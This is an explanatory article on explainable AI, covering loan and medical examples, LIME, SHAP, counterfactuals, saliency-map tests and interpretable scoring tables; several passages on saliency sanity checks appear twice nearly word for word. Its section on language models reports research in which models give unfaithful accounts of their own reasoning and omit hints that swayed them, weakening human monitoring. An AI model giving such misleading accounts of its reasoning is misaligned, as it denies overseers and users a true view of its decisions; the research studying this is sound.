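# Explainable AI for Auditing and for Human Decisions

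## What counts as an explanation of an AI decision, and who needs one?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The system is usually a model, a program that has learned from past cases to turn an input (an application form, a chest X-ray) into an output (a score, a diagnosis). Researchers have built explanations into AI programs since the 1970s. The field grew quickly in the 2010s because the most accurate models of that decade were also the hardest to understand.

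A person with high debt and only a short time in their current job applies for a loan. The lender's model gives the application an approval score of 0.2, and the lender refuses the loan because its threshold is 0.5. If the applicant asks why, the lender could answer that 0.2 is less than 0.5. That is true but doesn't explain why the score was low. A better answer would depend on how the model works and who is asking.

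### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the model passes the form through millions of learned numbers. Nobody, including the people who built it, can follow how it gets from the form to the 0.2, so the model is a black box. A short formula that the lender keeps secret is also a black box to everyone outside the lender.

A lender with a black-box model can still offer a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced by a separate step after the model is built. For example, software might vary the figures on the form, record how the score changes, and report that debt and job tenure lowered it. Alternatively, the lender can use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. A scorecard that subtracts points for debt and adds points for each year in the job would qualify, since the applicant could redo the sum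 by hand. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) notes that some scholars reserve "interpretable" for models like the scorecard and "explainable" for post-hoc methods, while others define the terms differently.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why an applicant's loan was denied. A global explanation covers the model as a whole: its purpose, which inputs matter most and where it tends to fail. *Meaningful XAI* compares global explanations to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists the active molecules, dosages and side effects without mentioning any particular patient. The two kinds seem to affect people differently. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that local explanations raised people's immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global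 ones affected how well people thought they understood the system in the end.

### Plausible is not the same as faithful

An explanation of the refusal can also be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If the lender's black box had marked the applicant down for living in a particular postcode, but the post-hoc step reported debt and short employment, a loan officer would probably accept the report because those are the reasons a human lender would give.

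Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the computations inside one of its Claude language models as it added 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes parallel paths, one working out the rough size of the sum and another fixing its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Most readers would find that answer convincing, but it does not describe what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them.

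Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is true to the model, because anyone who knew what the model had done would not need the explanation. Checking whether people decide better with the explanation does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Whether people like an explanation, whether it is true to the model and whether it improves what they do are therefore separate questions, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

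The same paper makes two further points relevant to buyers and regulators of such systems. First, any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will misdescribe some cases. It therefore makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, than to demand perfection. Second, somebody has to test the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable". Researchers had treated attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words of its input, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

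*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem. Explanations that language models write about their own answers are a particular worry. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call them highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. They also cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

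Conversely, a faithful explanation can be useful even when it gives a bad reason for the decision. If a report correctly showed that a model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, the loan officer would consider that a bad reason, and someone checking the model would very much want to know about it.

### Four audiences

*Meaningful XAI* uses European and French legal texts to identify four audiences for explanations: the team that builds the system, the person who operates it, the citizen it affects, and the regulator, judge or auditor who examines it. Any of them might ask about the refused loan, but each would want to know something different.

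Developers use explanations to look for faults. Stumpf, in *Transparency and Explainable AI (XAI)*, reproduces an experiment with a flawed image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw which parts of the images had influenced its answers, and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample was small, and all the students had taken a machine learning course, so they knew what kind of mistake to look for, as developers do but few other people would. Developers also seem to be the main users of explanations. In interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), organisations said they used local explanations mostly to help their own engineers and data scientists check models before release, and seldom to inform end users.

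An auditor tests claims, such as a lender's claim that its model does not discriminate by race. A single rejected application cannot show whether that claim is true. *AI, Explain Yourself*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that in credit scoring, discrimination may emerge only in the system's aggregate performance. Auditors also have more reason than developers to be suspicious of an explanation, because the lender often supplies it and has a motive to make it flattering when legal liability is at stake.

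The decision-maker receives the model's output as advice and makes the final decision, like a loan officer who sees the 0.2 and may override it. This person has to judge when to follow the advice. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The hoped-for result is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. If the officer alone would judge 70 of 100 applications correctly and the model alone 80, the pair has to get more than 80 right. An officer who follows every score gets 80 right, the same as the model alone. A decision-maker's needs can also change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and wants to know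 how it assessed a particular patient once treatment begins.

The applicant may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different result next time. Some laws grant a right to an explanation so that people can contest a decision. To get a different result, the applicant needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. For example, it might state how much less debt the applicant would have needed for the score to pass 0.5. People in this position often have little technical knowledge, and *Information That Matters* (2024) adds that information about the intention behind a system is relevant to them.

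One explanation rarely serves all these people, partly because more precise explanations tend to be harder to read. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) followed the development of LungX, a clinical AI system, and found that the closer people work with a model, the more accurate an explanation they need. Developers can handle that accuracy, but clinicians needed explanations that were both accurate, so they could rely on the system with confidence, and simple, because many lacked basic knowledge of AI and had to justify the decision to a patient.

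A loan officer with a queue of applications needs the essentials quickly, while an applicant preparing a challenge has time to study a longer document. People's interests also conflict, however well an explanation is written. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formality that auditors and regulators require may clash with the simplicity that end users want and with managers' need to build trust. Detail that helps an auditor may also expose trade secrets or show a dishonest applicant how to fool the model. Mueller and colleagues complain that most proposed systems ignore such differences and give everyone the same generic explanation.

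### From MYCIN to the DARPA programme

Early AI programs were easier to explain faithfully. MYCIN, a research prototype from the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules from specialists. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated at 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

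Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN explained its reasoning. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could settle the question, then tried to establish their conditions, and asked the doctor for information when necessary. It stored every goal and rule in a tree. A doctor who did not see the point of a question could type WHY, and MYCIN would go one step up the tree and print the goal that the question served and the rule linking them. Typing HOW moved down the tree to show the evidence for a conclusion.

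In one session, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program displays a message that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts already established, and prints the rule, which also requires a fourth. When the doctor types WHY again, it displays the next goal, which is to determine the organism's identity. When the doctor asks how MYCIN got the result of the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

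These explanations were more or less faithful by construction, because MYCIN printed the rules it was actually running, but they could still disappoint. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and was surprised at how little the explanations accomplished. One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but had no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN also couldn't explain why it considered one hypothesis before another, which often depended on the order in which somebody had entered the rules. The loan applicant could likewise receive a perfectly faithful report that debt lowered the score, but no justification for counting debt that way.

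Rule-based systems proved expensive to build and brittle in practice, and models that learn from data overtook them. Unlike rule-based systems, these models could not print the chain of rules behind a decision. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a programme to make them more explainable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) set out the plan for prospective bidders, covering explainable models, the interfaces that would present the explanations, and the psychology of explanation. The research ran from 2017 to 2021.

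*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the programme's aim as AI that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Gunning told Communications of the ACM that people should know "when they can trust it and when they shouldn't trust it". By this standard, an explanation that leads a loan officer to reject a wrong score has succeeded, even though it lowered the officer's trust.

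About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, lists the lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong. That last result is encouraging, but Turek gives no effect sizes, and the result is in tension with evidence that people find language models' explanations persuasive when the answer is wrong. One study he reports shows that people can understand a model without making the right decision. Radiologists who saw example images chosen to explain an algorithm's diagnoses of collapsed lung were better at predicting the algorithm's diagnosis than at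 predicting the condition itself.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the programme's own retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), concluded that there was no universal solution because different users need different explanations. It also concluded that measuring whether an explanation works remained a challenge, and that carefully designed user studies were indispensable. The team had planned to build a computational model of how explanation works in people, but this proved too ambitious and they settled for descriptive models. The programme began with the assumption that explainability would reduce accuracy, but in some cases training a system to explain itself improved its performance.

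Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, tested whether explaining a drone's decisions afterwards could teach users to work out for themselves which drone was better for a mission. The effect was small. On reflection, they thought explanations would help more before a decision, while the person and the AI are still choosing. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also urges this change.

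## How do after-the-fact explanations work, and are they true to the model?

Researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and drew a new saliency map at each stage. A map that describes the network should change as its weights are replaced. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised, so they cannot have been showing what it had learned.

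Integrated Gradients' maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the numbers, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person comparing the pictures would probably have concluded that little had changed.

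For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels had no real connection to the images. On a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines without access to the network or its training data, and its pictures looked strikingly like the maps that had failed.

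Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one bird on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight the bird because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, and the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients to it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) was closer to the original finding, as all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation.

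Developers of new methods now run the test on their own maps, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does. But passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, because it shows only that the map depends on the model, and a badly wrong map could too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* points out that nobody knows what the correct map is.

Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2022) instead used radiologists as the standard for judging seven widely used saliency methods. The heatmaps were worse than the radiologists at picking out disease on chest X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

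A poor score on this benchmark can have two causes. The model may have relied on the diseased area while the heatmap failed to show it. Or the model may have relied on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's marker on the film, and the heatmap showed this faithfully, in which case the model is at fault. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a heatmap can locate disease than of whether it is true to the model. Whatever the cause, a doctor who assumes that the hottest region is diseased will sometimes look in the wrong place.

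Most explanations of AI decisions still come after the decision. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call local post-hoc methods currently the most prominent way to get an explanation. These methods work on any model, so a lender can keep its most accurate black box and add explanations later.

### LIME and Shapley values

Suppose the lender's model gives a score of 0.9 to an applicant with neither high debt nor a short time in their job, 0.4 to one with only high debt, 0.3 to one with only a short time in their job, and 0.2 to one with both. The refused applicant has both. Real forms have many more fields, but two are enough to show how the methods differ.

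LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near one case. The software makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the scores, giving each input a fixed weight. Copies closest to the real application count most in the fit. The explanation consists of the formula's input weights.

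The same model can yield different formulas, depending on which applicants count as close to the real one. If all four combinations count equally, the best straight-line fit subtracts 0.3 for debt and 0.4 for the short job. If the fit leaves out the applicant with neither problem as too different from the real one, it subtracts only 0.1 for debt and 0.2 for the short job.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score. In principle, the software adds the applicant's inputs one at a time, records how far the score moves at each step, and does this for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is its average move. In symbols, for input $j$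 out of $d$ inputs:

$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq [d]\setminus \{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\},x)-v(J,x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the application and $J$ is a set of inputs that the software has already added. The term $v(J,x)$ is the model's average score when those inputs have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants in general. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $J$ come before $j$.

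To keep the sum short, take the applicant with neither problem as the baseline. There are then only two orders.

| Order | Change from debt | Change from short job |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then job | 0.9 to 0.4: −0.5 | 0.4 to 0.2: −0.2 |
| Job first, then debt | 0.3 to 0.2: −0.1 | 0.9 to 0.3: −0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The two values sum to −0.7, which is exactly the fall from 0.9 to 0.2.

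The Shapley values correctly divide 0.7 points between two causes, but they don't show the applicant what to change. An applicant who stays longer in the job and keeps the debt scores 0.4, and one who pays off the debt and changes nothing else scores 0.3. Either problem alone keeps the score below the 0.5 needed for approval. An applicant who added the job's share of 0.4, the larger of the two, to the current score of 0.2 would get 0.6 and wrongly expect that staying longer in the job would be enough.

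Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so the software usually works from a sample. It also fills in the inputs missing from each subset with other people's values, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The Shapley values then depend partly on how the model scores these imaginary people. Günther and colleagues show that, in the extreme case where two inputs always have the same value, someone could change the model's Shapley values by altering its scores for impossible combinations, without changing any score that a real applicant would get.

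### Counterfactuals and heatmaps

A counterfactual explanation is closer to what the refused applicant needs. The software looks for the smallest change $v$ to the application $x$ that reverses the decision $c$:

$$\min_{v}\ \|v\| \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+v)\neq c(x)$$

Only one of the four combinations scores above 0.5. The counterfactual is therefore that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had had less debt and more time in the job, which shows the applicant that both have to change.

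On a real form, debt and job tenure are amounts, so the "smallest" change has no meaning until somebody decides how many months in a job count as much as a thousand pounds of debt. Practical software also searches by rules of thumb, so it finds a nearby application that the model would approve, but this may not be the nearest one.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map. The simplest version calculates the gradient, which is how much the model's score for a class would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM works with larger regions. An image network processes a picture in layers, and the last convolutional layer (the kind that scans for visual patterns) produces a stack of small grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score for, say, pneumonia responds to it, then adds up the weighted grids and stretches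 the result over the X-ray as a heatmap. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* attributes the wide use of such maps to their simplicity and practicality. They don't require altering or retraining the network, but they are coarse.

Other methods produce finer pictures. Guided Backpropagation traces the score back to individual pixels, setting negative signals to zero at each step where it applies this rule. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by the Grad-CAM map. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the real image. Like SHAP, it produces numbers that sum to the difference between the model's scores for the real image and the baseline.

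### Testing the heatmaps

Researchers had often chosen among saliency methods by how good the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not rely on appearance.

In one test, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and drew a new map at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as its weights are replaced. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, so they cannot have been showing what it had learned.

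In Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the model's layers. But the signs of the map's values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the model's answer, stopped matching the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone comparing the maps by eye would probably have concluded that little had changed.

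In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images, because the labels no longer had anything to do with what the images showed. On a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines without access to the network or its training data, and its pictures looked strikingly like the maps that had failed.

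Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one bird on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight the bird, because there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, and the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients to it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) was closer to the original finding, as all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation.

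Developers still run the test on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does. Passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, because it shows only that the map depends on the model, and a badly wrong map could too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also points out that nobody knows what the correct map is.

In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and other researchers instead used radiologists as the standard. They measured how well seven widely used saliency methods located disease on chest X-rays, and the heatmaps did worse than the radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

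A poor score on this benchmark can have two causes. The network may have relied on the diseased area while the heatmap failed to show it, or the network may have relied on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's marker on the film, and the heatmap showed that correctly. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a heatmap can locate disease than of whether it is true to the model. With either cause, a doctor who assumes the hottest region is the diseased one will sometimes look in the wrong place.

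### When the methods disagree

Another check is to run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used such methods daily. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

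The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, since LIME reports the weights of a formula and SHAP reports shares of a score. They did expect the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations have in common:

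$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

A stricter version counts an input only if it also has the same rank in both lists.

The study compared six methods in 15 pairs. One test used a neural network that predicted, from only seven inputs, whether a risk-scoring program called COMPAS would rate a criminal defendant as high or low risk. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, agreement ranged from strong to almost none. LIME and a common version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both divided the picture into large regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 at the level of single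 pixels. On tabular data, disagreement was either similar for neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler model, or stronger for neural networks.

In a separate online study, the researchers showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to people from universities and industry, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose the SHAP explanation in two thirds of disagreements, which may reflect SHAP's popularity but is not evidence that it was the most faithful.

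One response is to train models on which explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between these methods to the training objective, so developers can control how much they disagree. The loan officer would then be less likely to see contradictory explanations, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

Even a single method can give contradictory explanations when a lender retrains its model. Suppose two inputs, such as salary and monthly deposits, carry nearly the same information (collinearity). Training can then produce equally accurate models that rely more on one or the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, and a computer has checked the core argument. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs above the other, and a stable ranking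 must keep that order for every equally good model. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to the models that rely more on the lower-ranked input. An applicant might hear in March that salary was the main reason for the refusal, and in June that it was deposits, even though both explanations were faithful. A lender could avoid this by reporting a tie, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

### What the theorems prove

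Two explanation methods, such as a gradient and a Shapley value, can give opposite signs and both be correct. Suppose a model's only input is income, and an applicant scores 0.2 when the average applicant scores 0.6. Shapley values must sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income gets −0.4. The gradient is positive if earning slightly more would raise this applicant's score and negative if it would lower it, but the Shapley value is −0.4 in both cases.

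Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for every feature attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete here means that the attributions sum to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. Linear means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone.

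Suppose someone uses such attributions to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that the score rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Whatever rule the person uses to read the attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

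where both are worst-case figures over all the models the lender might have. Flipping a coin, with 0.5 on each, already reaches this limit.

The proof constructs two models. For applicants like this one, the score rises with income in one model and falls with income in the other. The proof then adjusts each model's scores for very different applicants until the average, and with it the attribution, equals the same chosen number. Nobody can then tell the two models apart by looking at the attribution.

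The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood in question, for which a single training example can be enough. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further away. Moderately complex neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions reveal the model's behaviour.

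Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case, which may be rare, since training might never produce such awkward models. For a family of curves too simple for their main theorem to apply, they show that the attribution still has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, and three image datasets. To find the right answers, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the model again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

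Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that drew the kind of conclusion the theorem undermines. The study took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. In general, a value of zero does not show that changing the input would make no difference.

Günther and colleagues, a group that includes Ulrike von Luxburg of the University of Tübingen, set a lower bar. They require only that the recipient learn something about the model from the explanation that the prediction alone would not have revealed. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models that, as far as the applicant knows, the lender might be using. Once the applicant learns the score $f(x_0)$, the remaining candidates are the set $P$ of models that would give the same score. Once the applicant also has the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$, only a smaller set $Q$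 may remain, the members of $P$ for which that explanation would come out the same:

$$P=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}, \qquad Q=\{g\in P: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other applicants, the models in $Q$ can produce fewer patterns of predictions than those in $P$. An explanation that only repeats the score is therefore uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful.

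| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient is limited in size and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a limited depth, or the score cannot change quickly and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
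| Counterfactual, guaranteed nearest | (no such result) | the model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A loan applicant might learn that the lender would have approved them with £5,000 of debt and three years in the job. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, the applicant can't infer that it would also approve them with £4,800 of debt. The explanation gives the model's decision only for an applicant with exactly those details, and the model could refuse everyone whose details are slightly different. More explanations don't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. A sufficiently flexible model can match each one by changing its behaviour in a tiny region.

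Günther and colleagues conjectured that useful local explanations exist for every case only when the model is already simple. They prove one version of this for tabular data, but the last row of the table is an exception. If the lender guarantees that a counterfactual is the nearest one, the applicant knows that no smaller change would have worked, and so learns about a whole region, even when the model is complex. Practical counterfactual software does not provide this guarantee.

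The negative results also depend on a demanding standard of proof, which counts a model as excluded only if the explanation makes it impossible. The researchers leave open whether someone who reasons with probabilities could learn more from many explanations. The theorems are also consistent with some neural networks being smooth and predictable, but an applicant who doesn't know that the lender's model is one of them has no basis for generalising from the explanation. The lender could help by guaranteeing a limit on how quickly the score can change.

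### Asking a narrower question

Defenders of these methods can accept all the theorems and still use them. Günther and colleagues deny that their results make post-hoc explanations useless. A developer looking for bugs can treat an odd attribution as a lead, check it another way, and lose little if it is wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other tests. False leads are less acceptable in high-stakes decisions, which is partly why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants people to stop explaining black boxes there.

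A method can also be reliable when the question is narrow enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient perfectly answers whether a very small change in an input would affect the score, within a small enough neighbourhood. SHAP is similarly suited to comparing an applicant with others when the model adds up separate effects, one per input. Each input's Shapley value then equals its effect for that applicant minus its average effect. This still doesn't show what would happen at a slightly different income if the effect of income can change abruptly.

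Once the question is clear, it may be simpler to put it to the model directly. If the lender wants to know whether debt affects this applicant's score, it can change the debt figure many times and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how well this works for checking whether a model responds to an input that it ought to ignore. Suppose the score cannot change faster than a rate $L$, the tester tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$, and a change of at least $\varepsilon$ counts as an effect. The test never mistakes an ignored input for one that matters, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

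$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

In one example, which tests ten pixels where a watermark might appear, roughly 20,000 runs of the model give a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs tested. A loan applicant usually cannot run the model and has to rely on someone who can, such as the lender, who might manipulate the explanation.

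### A language model's account of itself

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply is also a post-hoc explanation and is not guaranteed to be faithful, as Claude showed when it claimed to have added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method. Reasoning models look more promising because they write out their thinking at length before they answer, so the text can influence the answer. But the text can still leave out the deciding factor.

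Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by giving it a question with a misleading hint about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they know the hint influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) builds on earlier experiments in which reasoning models failed to mention such hints even in their thinking. It found that faithfulness varies widely between model families. Models in every family mentioned hints that apply social pressure, such as a user's own opinion, less often than hints that involve breaking a rule. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model as an adviser, since a loan officer who mentions which way they are leaning gives the model a social-pressure hint.

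*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the thinking with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had swayed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Only the thinking mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, both did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore miss the hint's influence about two thirds of the time, while someone who also reads the thinking would see the hint mentioned in 88% of cases.

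That 88% probably overstates how faithful the thinking is. The researchers looked for keywords from the hint, so a model that mentioned the hint and then claimed to have worked out the answer independently could count as acknowledging it. The method also covers only influences that researchers have planted. Reading the thinking may also become less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

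## What would an inherently explainable system look like, and what does it cost?

A lender can avoid the question of whether an explanation is true to the model by using an inherently interpretable model instead of a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes these as models restricted in form so that people can use them or so they obey what experts know about the field. The right restriction depends on the data. Limiting a model to a few inputs makes sense for a loan form but not for an X-ray, where each input is a single pixel.

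### Points tables and rule lists

The easiest model to check is a sparse scoring system, which is a short table of whole-number points. Suppose the lender uses this one:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| No missed payments in the past three years | +3 |
| Savings worth at least three months' income | +1 |
| Debt above half of yearly income | −2 |
| Less than two years in the current job | −2 |

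The lender approves anyone with 2 points or more. The refused applicant has missed no payments, but has low savings, high debt and only a year in the job. Their total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

The applicant can redo this sum and work out every way to pass. No single improvement is enough, because paying down the debt or staying in the job raises the total only to 1, and building up savings raises it only to 0. Any two would be enough. A counterfactual explanation often gives only one way to pass, and Rudin points out that it is hard to know in advance which way would be easiest for a particular person.

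The loan officer can see what the table leaves out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, and adjust for it. This is harder with a secret score. COMPAS, the risk-scoring program for criminal defendants, doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits it.

Doctors have designed hundreds of scoring systems by hand. Software can also learn one from past cases, by searching a family of simple models $\mathcal{F}$ for the model $f$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

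$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\bigl(\text{share of past cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)\bigr)$$

The size might be the number of rows in the table. The number $\lambda$ sets how much an extra row must reduce the error to be included. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the software adds a row only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

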